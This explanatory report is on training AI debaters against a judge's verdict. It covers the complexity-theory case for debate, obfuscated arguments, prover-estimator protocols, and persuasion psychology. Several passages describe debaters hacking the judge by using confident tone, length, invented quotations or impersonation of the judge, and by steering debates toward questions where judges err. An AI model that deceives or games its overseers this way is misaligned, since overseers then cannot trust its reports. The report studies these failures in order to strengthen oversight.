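# Whether training AI debaters for persuasion rewards good arguments or superficial cues

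## How debaters are trained on a judge's verdict

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot easily check. Two models, usually copies of the same language model, argue against each other before a judge. The judge can be a person, but in most training experiments it is another language model that is weaker or less well informed than the debaters. The judge reads the arguments and gives a verdict, and the winning debater receives a higher reward than the losing one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that people could use it to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

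The reward depends almost entirely on the judge's verdict. A debater can earn it with a better argument, but also with a confident tone, a long answer, a claim of expertise or smooth prose, if those persuade the judge.

Suppose one model is asked for a formula that yields only prime numbers. It proposes n² + n + 41 and points out that this gives primes for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 (41, 43, 47 and 53). A second model has to convince the judge that the formula fails. In one version of its speech, it writes that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. In another, it writes that the proposal is plainly inadequate, that any number theorist would see the problem at once, that four cases prove nothing, and that the judge should not hesitate to reject it.

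Both speeches defend the same true conclusion. If the judge rejects the formula after either one, both earn full reward, and training makes both styles more likely. If the judge does the multiplication and is not persuaded by the second speech, training makes only the first style more likely. The difference matters if the first model next makes the true claim that n² + n is always even. The second model can reuse its lines about number theorists and unproved cases almost word for word, but it cannot produce a counterexample because none exists. More generally, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) argue in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that rewarding low-effort strategies such as repetition and baseless claims should not make verdicts more accurate if those strategies persuade equally well whichever side is true.

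### Why a verdict stands in for the answer

Developers don't need a judge when a program can check the answer. For mathematics problems with known solutions, or code with a good set of tests, they can reward correct output directly, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Many tasks can't be checked this way. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, mention summaries of long documents, open-ended research, and value judgments with trade-offs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add creative writing and the design of experiments, and observe that training in such areas already relies heavily on ratings. Training on these ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply them and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when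 a model does. Human ratings are expensive and typically collected in advance, so they lag behind the model being trained, while model ratings are quick but brittle.

A judge who rates a single answer also has no help evaluating it. In its post on the 2018 proposal, OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that researches holidays and recommends Alaska. The judge can hardly tell whether Alaska is the best choice. An opponent with a reason to disagree can raise objections, and the two can narrow their dispute to a fact simple enough for the judge to check.

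Researchers mostly study the method on tasks with known answers, where it is least needed, because they must know the truth to check whether verdicts track it. They pick mathematics, code or reading comprehension, leave the correct answers out of the reward, and use them only for scoring. Kenton and colleagues say their most critical open question is whether the results carry over to tasks without an answer key.

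### One training step

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a training loop that begins by giving the model a competition-style mathematics question. The model reasons in private, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer. The same model, under a different prompt, reads the question and the visible solution and writes a short critique. A weaker model, acting as judge, reads the question, solution and critique and decides whether the final answer is correct.

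The judge votes eight times independently to reduce the effect of chance. If r is the share of votes for the solution, its writer receives a reward of r and the critic receives 1 − r. Six votes out of eight, for example, give the writer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critique that exceeds its word limit loses a little of its reward, in proportion to the excess, and a response in the wrong format scores −1 instead. The learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-reward responses more likely and lower-reward responses less likely. Neither the rewards nor the updates use the reference answer. Because the same model plays both roles, each step trains it both to write solutions and to criticise them.

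Arnesen and colleagues used a different update. Whenever the debater in training had a turn, they sampled two speeches for the same side, continued each version of the debate to its end, and took the judge's average final confidence in that side as the speech's reward. The model then learned to prefer one speech over the other with a target probability of

σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and γ is a constant that they set to 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. Both speeches argue for the same answer, so all of that pressure bears on how to argue and none of it on which answer to give.

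In both experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the debaters were trained. Arnesen and colleagues had already fine-tuned their judge on verdicts by human judges, but not on speeches by the debaters it would reward. Because the judge doesn't change, debaters can exploit any consistent mistake it makes throughout training.

### Who speaks, and for which side

In debates over multiple-choice questions, the experimenter usually assigns one debater to defend the right answer and the other to defend a tempting wrong one. For open questions, a *proposer* offers a solution and a *critic* attacks it, as in the loop above. Kenton and colleagues reward the critic whenever the proposer loses, even if the solution was right. Elasky and colleagues give the critic more freedom by letting it first decide whether it agrees with the proposer.

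In *consultancy*, the one-sided baseline for debate, a single model tries to convince the judge and no opponent replies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats consultancy as a simulation of the signal that ordinary RLHF provides, and lets the judge question the consultant. The details of this baseline affect how well debate compares with it. Many experimenters make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that this handicaps consultancy, since the model must argue for something it would not endorse, so they let their consultant defend its own solution.

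*Self-play* means training or testing a model against a copy of itself. It supplies an equally strong opponent throughout training, but it makes progress hard to see because two identical debaters who swap sides each win half the time, however good they are. Arnesen and colleagues therefore measured *win rate* in a tournament between versions saved at different points in training. Every pair debated each question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others.

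Researchers can also apply pressure toward winning without training anything. In *best-of-N* sampling, they draw N outputs and keep the one that the judge, or a stand-in for the judge, scores highest. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), works out how strong this pressure is. Rank a pool of 50 answers from worst (1) to best (50) by the judge's score and draw n of them, with repeats allowed. The answer of rank k comes out on top with probability

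(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite has a 2% chance of appearing in one draw and about an 18% chance of appearing in ten. The method is easy to vary. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only select behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, whereas training can strengthen a habit that was almost absent at the start.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Studies of debate report two quantities with similar names. *Judge accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct, and *proposer accuracy* is the share of proposed solutions that are correct, regardless of the verdict. Only judge accuracy is meaningful when the experimenter assigns the answers, but proposer accuracy matters more when the aim is to train a model that people will later use without a debate.

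The two can move in opposite directions. Here are invented figures for 100 questions, before and after a training run in which the critic has learned to sound devastating:

| | Correct solutions | Of these, accepted | Wrong solutions | Of these, rejected | Proposer accuracy | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 60% | 80% |
| After | 75 | 30 | 25 | 24 | 75% | 54% |

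The proposer has become better even though the judge has become much worse. This is possible because the proposer learns from differences in reward. After training, a correct solution still wins 40% of the time and a wrong one only 4%, so correct solutions still receive more reward on average. Arcadia Alignment likewise observes that the judge's signal has to be informative on average but need not improve. The direction of the judge's errors also matters. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

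Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives an identity that ties these quantities together. Let p be the share of solutions that the judge accepts, a the proposer's accuracy, F the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and M the share of correct ones that it rejects. Then

p − a = (1 − a)F − aM.

A proposer that learns to make its errors convincing raises F, which raises p while a stays the same. The gap between p and a can never exceed 1 − a, the share of solutions that are wrong. A model that is right on 90% of questions can therefore look at most ten points better than it is, compared with eighty points for a model that is right on 20%. An experiment on questions the proposer already answers well can show only a small amount of this failure, so a reassuring result from one is weaker evidence than it seems.

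Judge accuracy can also be misleading. A judge who accepted every solution without reading it would score 75% in the second row of the table. To guard against this, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for verdicts unrelated to the truth, and Elasky and colleagues average separate scores for right and wrong solutions. A judge may also have known the answer before the debate, so Carro and colleagues asked for an answer both before and after it.

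*Judge hacking* means winning more verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors while correctness stalls or falls. It is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward.

### Arguments and cues

*Argument quality* here means how well an argument's content supports its conclusion, not how convincing people find it. A *peripheral cue* is a feature that sways a verdict without bearing on whether the claim is true. The term comes from the psychology of persuasion, as does *elaboration*, which *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines as "the extent to which a person carefully thinks about issue-relevant information". In the paper's example, one citizen evaluates a tax reform proposal by going to the library, consulting a tax lawyer and recalculating the family's taxes under the new rules,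 while another backs the proposal because the Secretary of the Treasury did.

Elaboration depends on both motivation and ability, and a shortage of either reduces it. A judge who wants to get the verdict right but cannot follow the mathematics may have to rely on who sounds more credible. Motivation is an awkward word for a language model, but effort still applies, since a model can either work through a solution line by line or paraphrase what it has just read. Elasky and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between judges that treat a critic's speech as a claim to verify and judges that treat it as testimony to summarize.

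The same feature of a text can be an argument or a superficial cue. A quotation, for example, is evidence if the judge can confirm it and it bears on the question, and a superficial cue otherwise. In the debates that Arnesen and colleagues ran, the debaters could read a short story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted, with a mark on those that really occurred in it. One debater, who had to argue that a family was travelling as missionaries, quoted a character who looks forward to a good-sized community and plenty of babies, and called this a hallmark of missionary colonization. Even if the quotation is genuine, it is not evidence that the family was on a mission.

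Length is also hard to classify as argument or superficial cue, because another hundred words may hold the counterexample or may repeat the accusation, and a word limit cuts both. Even a speaker's looks can count as evidence. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) cites an example from the earlier literature in which an attractive face in an advertisement for a beauty product suggests that the product works. The paper rejects the division between cues and arguments, treating them as functionally equivalent kinds of evidence. Someone who trusts an expert is also reasoning from a premise, that experts tend to be right. That seems a fair account of how people think. But a premise can be false, and this one can't help a judge choose between two copies of the same model, since neither has any expertise that the other lacks.

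### What would count as evidence

No word list can separate good arguments from superficial cues, so researchers look for indirect signs of what training has strengthened. The clearest sign is whether accuracy rises with win rate. If debaters that win more often also lead the judge to the right answer more often, or propose more correct solutions, what they learned is at least correlated with truth. If they win more but accuracy doesn't improve, they have learned to persuade. It matters which kind of accuracy a study reports, for the reasons above.

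Researchers also ask whether the learned style convinces judges it was not trained on. A habit that exploits one model's quirk should be less persuasive to another model, whereas a sound argument should remain persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by having an untrained judge from a different model score the same debaters. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because judges can share a weakness. Zhou found that after a model learned to get wrong answers past one judge model, its wrong answers also got past judges from other model families more often.

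The remaining sign is how the text changes. Arnesen and colleagues counted quoted words and repeated quotations. Kenton and colleagues read transcripts and found, among other things, solutions that impersonated the judge and critiques that invented quotations. Such findings leave little doubt about what the reward has strengthened. Subtler changes are harder to interpret. More quotations may not mean more relevant ones, and the absence of obvious tricks is weak evidence that an argument is good. In Zhou's experiment, the persuasive wrong answers were tidy and shorter than the ones they replaced, but they contained mistakes in the arithmetic.

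## What theory says a verdict-based reward selects for

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) rests its case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact that might come up, while an opponent needs to find only one contradiction. In the paper's example, two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. The honest debater says it shows a cat and points to the cat's green eye. The other says it shows a dog and that the green patch is a blade of grass. But grass would continue above or below the patch, so the dishonest debater has to tell another lie to support the first. The dispute soon narrows to the colour of a single pixel, which the honest debater can reveal. If lying is generally this hard, training on verdicts should produce honest debaters, because they will win.

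Irving and colleagues don't take the claim for granted. They call it an empirical question for any particular setting.

### The complexity result

They also put the idea in mathematical form by replacing the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Questions that H can answer alone belong to the class P. If a debater may hand H a statement x to check, H can also settle questions q of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) = 1?", which make up the class NP. Once an opponent may reply with a statement y, the first debater wins only if

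there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

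Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half's count is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half to be split next. After 1,000 halvings a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does some addition and one primality test, and that is enough to catch an error of even one in the total. But the opponent must know at every step which half is wrong, and the best known way of counting these primes takes something like 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. The theorem assumes the debaters have that much computing power.

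Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, and their one experiment was small. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two search programs then revealed three pixels each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The true digit won 88.9% of the time when the opposing program had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when that program could change its answer during the debate.

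Debaters in this game could only reveal pixels and could not misreport them, so they could not win by sounding confident. Even so, the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only inked pixels. An honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing that the pixels where its strokes should be were blank. Debaters playing well against a fixed judge had exploited this weakness in the rules.

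### What the argument requires of the judge

In the theorem, the designer picks a judging program that suits the problem and makes no mistakes, but a person or a language model does make mistakes. The condition "there is an x such that, for every y" covers every possible x, including any sentence that tricks the judge H into accepting a falsehood. If no reply can undo the trick, optimal play will use it.

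Irving and colleagues name several ways a human judge could fall short. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater might open with a falsehood that the judge already believes. A short debate can stand in for a large tree of arguments only if the judge treats one exposed flaw as decisive, but a judge who hears one emotionally convincing point and one weak one may go on believing the convincing point after the opponent has refuted the weak one. The debaters also have to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Irving and colleagues suggest that debate becomes powerful only above some threshold of judging ability, and leave open whether people are above it.

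One possible safeguard is a rule that any debater caught in a lie loses. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that under this rule, optimal debaters never lie if lies are easier to refute than truths. The study did not require its human judges to apply the rule, partly because a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied.

The 2018 paper also addresses the objection that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but without an independent test of honesty, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded. So the game stays strictly competitive, and its correctness depends on each debater exposing the other's lies.

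Real training stops well short of optimal play and strengthens whatever the better-rewarded speeches had more of. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which a trait spreads to the extent that it correlates with reproductive success, or here, with reward. A trait that no output displays cannot spread. In the paper's simulations, the reward depended on a hidden quality variable, and traits that correlated with quality also became more common. A confident tone could therefore become more common even if the judge ignores tone, as long as the better speeches happen to be the confident ones. More confidence in the transcripts does not by itself prove that confidence swayed the judge.

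### A model with quality and cues

A small model helps show when cues do damage. The model and its numbers are this report's own illustration, not a published result or an estimate from data.

Give each speech an argument quality q and a strength c for its peripheral cues. Let w be the judge's sensitivity to quality and v the judge's sensitivity to cues. In a debate between A and B, the log-odds that A wins (the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) are

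w(q_A − q_B) + v(c_A − c_B).

In consultancy, the log-odds that the judge accepts the consultant's answer are

wq + vc − b,

where b is the judge's initial scepticism. The logistic function σ turns either expression into a probability.

Earlier papers have also added arguments up in log-odds. Kovařík and Carey (2019) do this for independent pieces of evidence in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) also includes the debaters' messages in the sum and limits how far each debater can shift the judge's belief.

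Suppose now that w = v = 1, b = 1.5, and q is 2 for a speech defending a true answer and 1 for a speech defending a false one. The higher q for true answers reflects the usual rationale for adversarial debate, that the right side generally has more and better arguments, as described in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025). If half of the proposed answers are true, the results are as follows.

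| Setting | True answer accepted | False answer accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy without cues (c = 0) | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| Consultancy with cues (c = 2) | 92% | 82% | 55% |
| Debate, both sides use cues equally | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| The same debate, but cues distract the judge (w = 0.3) | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| A proposal faces a critic who alone uses cues (c = 2) | 18% | 8% | 55% |

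In consultancy, the cue raises the share of answers the judge accepts, true and false combined, from 50% to 87%, and the judge's accuracy drops from 62% to 55%. In debate, the term v(c_A − c_B) is zero when both debaters are plain or both are pompous, so argument quality affects the verdict as much as it did before. This argument for debate does not depend on the PSPACE result or on successful refutation.

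When both debaters use the cue, its effects cancel and the judge's accuracy is preserved, but each debater still has an incentive to use it. Suppose one debater learns to use the cue (c = 2) while its opponent, an earlier version of the same model, does not. Averaged over both sides of the question, the new version wins 84% of the time with arguments no better than before. Once the opponent also learns to use the cue, each wins half the time and accuracy returns to 73%, but a debater that dropped the cue on its own would win less often. An experimenter would see a rising win rate against earlier versions, flat accuracy and increasingly pompous speeches.

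If the cues also draw attention away from the content, accuracy falls even when they are balanced. Cutting w from 1 to 0.3 lowers accuracy from 73% to 57%. Two long speeches full of technical terms may have this effect on a judge with limited time, who loses track of the dispute even though neither side gains an advantage.

The sensitivities also determine what the debaters work on. Suppose that each has a fixed effort budget E to spend on extra quality and on cues, and that each further improvement costs more than the last, so that q² + c² = E². The most persuasive split then has

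q : c = w : v.

When w = v, a debater divides its effort equally between quality and cues, and each reaches 71% of the level it would reach if it got all the effort. If w falls to 0.3, quality drops to 29% and cues rise to 96%. If each additional unit of quality or cues took the same effort as the last, the debater would put all its effort into whichever the judge responds to more. Debaters can also lower w themselves by using cues that distract the judge, and a lower w rewards putting even more effort into cues.

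The ratio is the same in consultancy and in debate, and for true and false answers. So an opponent can improve the mix only by changing the judge's sensitivities, for instance by pointing out a false step that the judge can then check. If rebuttals doubled w to 2, the true side would win 88% of debates, and debaters would also do better to work on quality. This is roughly the result intended in the 2018 proposal. What raises or lowers w and v in people is a question for psychology.

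Cues don't cancel when only one role can use them. A critic can call any solution careless, while the solution's writer may have no equally effective cue. In the table's last row, the critic's cue counts against the proposal, so the log-odds of acceptance are q − 2 − 1.5. The judge accepts 18% of correct proposals and 8% of wrong ones. A correct proposal still receives more reward on average than a wrong one, but the cue reduces its advantage from 24 percentage points to 11. Training could still improve the proposer, but the signal is weaker. If the critic's cue rises to 5, the judge accepts about 1% of correct proposals and 0.4% of wrong ones, which leaves almost no signal. Something similar can happen with real models. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, before they introduced word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time.

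In the model, the judge can see the full quality of each case, but a judge with limited patience sees only part of it. Suppose the right answer has ten arguments behind it, each worth 0.6 in log-odds, and the wrong answer has three, each worth 1. The full evidence favours the right answer by 6 to 3. If each side may present only three arguments, the wrong answer wins by 3 to 1.8, even with no false statements or rhetoric. Kovařík and Carey derive the general form of this error, which depends on how much evidence each side has left when the debate ends. They also describe stalling, in which a debater keeps raising unlikely problems that each take the opponent a whole turn to explain away, until the judge gives up and goes with a first impression.

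### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a judge who ignores style and never tires can fail. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent had to know which half of the range was wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can often build arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called these *obfuscated arguments*.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly test whether a number is prime, and the test shows that this one is not, but finding its factors is much harder. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false. But the honest debater can't reliably tell which one, because a debater who could would be able to factor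 RSA-2048. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof that the primality test works.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a judge, who might learn that factoring is hard and discount the reply. Their worry came from debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could start from the wrong answer, pick a related subclaim that had about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer was wrong, argue for it, and repeat. After enough rounds, the debater was either defending something true or had collected so many substantial false premises that the wrong answer followed easily. The result looked like honest reasoning, because honest arguments on such questions are also long and also collapse if one step fails.

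Checking steps at random does little to expose a flawed argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who examines ten at random will miss it 99% of the time. The judge will find every checked step right in an honest argument and almost every one right in an obfuscated argument. In some of the honest arguments, the judge would have needed at least 99% confidence in individual steps to reach the correct verdict, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to ask.

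This greatly weakens the theoretical guarantees. Before the discovery, Barnes and Christiano had strengthened the 2018 result with cross-examination. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a debater may question a copy of its opponent that has no memory of the current debate, which makes it hard for the opponent to change its story midway. In theory, this extends the problems debate can resolve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, a judge can trust conclusions only in MA, roughly the questions with a written proof that a fast randomised program can check.

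In the model, raising w doesn't help, because the judge can't see the difference in quality and the debaters can only partly see it. Obfuscation consists entirely of content that bears on the question, so it isn't a peripheral cue, but a reward based on verdicts can still select for it.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, gives an answer and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error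 if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one. The estimator receives the opposite amount.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can identify the false one. The estimator gives each a 20% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.2. If the prover obfuscates the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.04. The prover gains little, because earning a reward requires identifying something the estimator got wrong. The prover also receives a small initial reward when its answer fits the estimator's opening estimate, which tends to favor correct answers.

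Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover with a suitable argument can secure a positive average payoff against any estimator. And for any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff low without needing vastly more computing power. But that estimator's work grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is now the number of subclaims at each step. For five subclaims this factor is 32,768. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff can also be tiny, at 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for a debate of depth d, where ρ measures how delicate the argument is. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 it is 1/256, while the last round alone can change the payoff by as much as 1.

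A "suitable" argument is one that the prover can carry through and that is also *stable*. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.) Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it. If two thirds do, overturning the majority means discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, and ρ is 4. If 50 out of 99 do, discrediting one favourable study is enough, and ρ is 50. With a 1% chance of error in each study, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong in the first case, but may have a 50% chance in the second.

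An honest prover whose only arguments are delicate will lose, because the protocol can't distinguish delicate arguments from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as safer than letting obfuscated arguments win. The restriction seems reasonable for empirical or legal questions, where a conclusion should rarely depend on one uncertain item. It is harder to accept for long mathematical proofs, where one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof.

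The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of stable problems, making honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. In its protocol, the second debater can win at once by showing that the first debater's breakdown is too sensitive. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim to dispute, using probabilities it can calculate. Suppose the first debater claims that two thirds of the studies support the drug when in fact most do not. Then at least a quarter of the studies it lists as favourable are misdescribed, so a random pick has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing a lie. Three levels deep, the chance is at least 1/64, and about 190 repetitions catch the liar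 at least 95% of the time.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, with access to people's verdicts but not to how they reach them. Training may still not find these honest strategies. In a small test in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), prover-estimator debate collapsed into degenerate strategies.

### Errors in the final judgment

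These protocols leave little room for tone or length to sway the judge, since the person judges only a small question at the end. But the proofs assume that judgment is correct, and a person can be reliably wrong about small questions too. A post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which.

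The fraction of questions a judge gets wrong depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters choose which questions reach the judge. If they learn to end their debates on that 1%, the judge could be wrong nearly every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about research by AI agents, whose mistakes would become concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

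The institute's post proposes letting the second debater overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions. The first debater could then win only with an argument that still works when any small set of the judge's answers is wrong. The rule works in theory for debaters with unlimited computing power, but someone still has to specify the ordinary distribution of questions used to measure that share.

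## Experiments on when people weigh arguments and when they follow cues

In the previous section's model, each judge has two sensitivities, w for argument quality and v for cues. In people, both change with circumstances, and social psychologists have run experiments since the 1970s to find out which circumstances matter. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) trace much of this work to a gap in earlier theories, which explained how people understand and evaluate arguments but left open whether people also change their minds in ways that take less effort.

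### Two theories of persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model* describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people compare the arguments with what they already know and come up with supporting thoughts or objections, which determine whether the message persuades them. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue such as the speaker's credentials. People take the central route only when they are both motivated and able to think about the arguments. The two routes are the ends of a continuum. The model predicts that the more people think about the arguments, which it calls elaboration, the more argument quality affects them and the less cues do.

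Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model*, from 1980, similarly distinguishes systematic processing, in which people examine the content closely, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule, such as that experts can be trusted or that longer messages are stronger. According to the model, people make only as much effort as they need to feel sufficiently confident. In 1991, Maheswaran and Chaiken found evidence for this principle. People who considered their task important examined the content closely in every condition, while those who considered it unimportant did so only when the message clashed with what they expected, and otherwise mostly relied on the heuristic.

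The models differ over what happens to cues when someone thinks hard. In Chaiken's model, a person can weigh arguments and follow cues at the same time. Suppose a judge reads a proof and notices that a professor wrote it. If the proof looks sound, the author's status may add to the judge's confidence. If the proof contains an obvious error, the error may cancel that effect. If the proof is hard to assess, the author's status may lead the judge to read doubtful steps charitably. This last case is *biased elaboration*, in which a person thinks about the content but a cue or an existing belief biases their thinking.

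The elaboration likelihood model also allows for biased thinking. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an online overview, describes a study of pen advertisements in which a good mood worked as a simple cue on people who thought little. People who thought more came up with more good points about the pen when they were in a good mood. So the disagreement is partly one of emphasis, but it matters in practice. A hard-working judge is a good defence against cues if effort simply displaces them, but only a partial defence if cues can steer that effort.

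### The exam experiment

Chaiken (1980) presented people with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. People with a personal stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. People without a stake changed theirs more when the communicator was likable, regardless of the number of arguments. In a second experiment, people without a stake found one argument from a likable communicator more persuasive than five from an unlikable one, while people with a stake found the five arguments slightly more persuasive.

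But the number of arguments can also be a cue, because a listener can count a speaker's points without considering whether any of them is sound. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman raised this objection in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981) and designed an experiment that kept the number fixed.

They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the university was considering policy changes and needed people to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each student then listened to a recording which argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The experimenters varied three things:

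- Half of the students learned that the changes would come the following year, in time to affect them, and half that they would come in ten years.
- Half learned that the recording drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, and half that it drew on a report by a class at a local high school.
- Half heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones. The strong version cited statistics and other data, for example that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied more on opinions and anecdotes, for example that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

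Both versions had eight arguments and were about the same length, and the same man read them. Crossing the three factors gave eight groups of about 18 students. Another 18 students gave their opinions without hearing any message. The table shows average agreement with the exam on a standardised scale, where 1 is roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

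| Exam would start | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

For students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 points on average and the expert source raised it by 0.12. For the other students, strong arguments raised it by 0.34 and the expert source by 0.71. In terms of the earlier model, a personal stake raised w and lowered v. The figures also depend on how bad the weak arguments were and how impressive the source was, so they aren't estimates of w and v.

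The statistical evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The change in the effect of argument quality was fairly clear (F(1, 137) = 6.05, p < 0.02), but the change in the effect of the source only just reached the conventional 5% threshold (F(1, 137) = 3.92). Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, using magazine advertisements with strong or weak claims, endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Greater involvement with the product increased the effect of claim strength and reduced the effect of the endorser.

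Differences in memory don't explain the exam result. Students with a stake recalled no more of the arguments than the others, and within each version the number of arguments students recalled was almost unrelated to how much they agreed. So a judge may be able to restate both sides of a debate accurately without having weighed them.

The students also rated how qualified the author was on an 11-point scale. Attributing the text to the commission instead of the school class raised this rating from 5.7 to 6.8. Using strong arguments instead of weak ones raised it much more, from 4.9 to 7.6. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* suggests that people may first infer a speaker's expertise from the arguments and then trust the speaker because of it. The paper shows that the 1981 results are compatible with this explanation and reports a later study in which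 perceived expertise accounted for part of the effect of argument quality.

If judges of AI debates do the same, a debater could earn a judge's trust with several sound, easily checked points and then rely on that trust when making a false claim the judge can't check. The judge would give the false claim too much credit despite reading carefully.

### Distraction and knowledge

Personal relevance mainly changes how much people want to think. *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976) tested the effect of limiting how much they can think. Students tracked an X flashing on a screen while they listened to a message. Distraction made a message with strong arguments less persuasive and a message with weak arguments more persuasive. The task interrupted the supporting thoughts students would otherwise have had about the strong arguments and the objections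 they would have had to the weak ones. Simply Psychology counts this among the clearest evidence that people on the central route are persuaded by their own thoughts.

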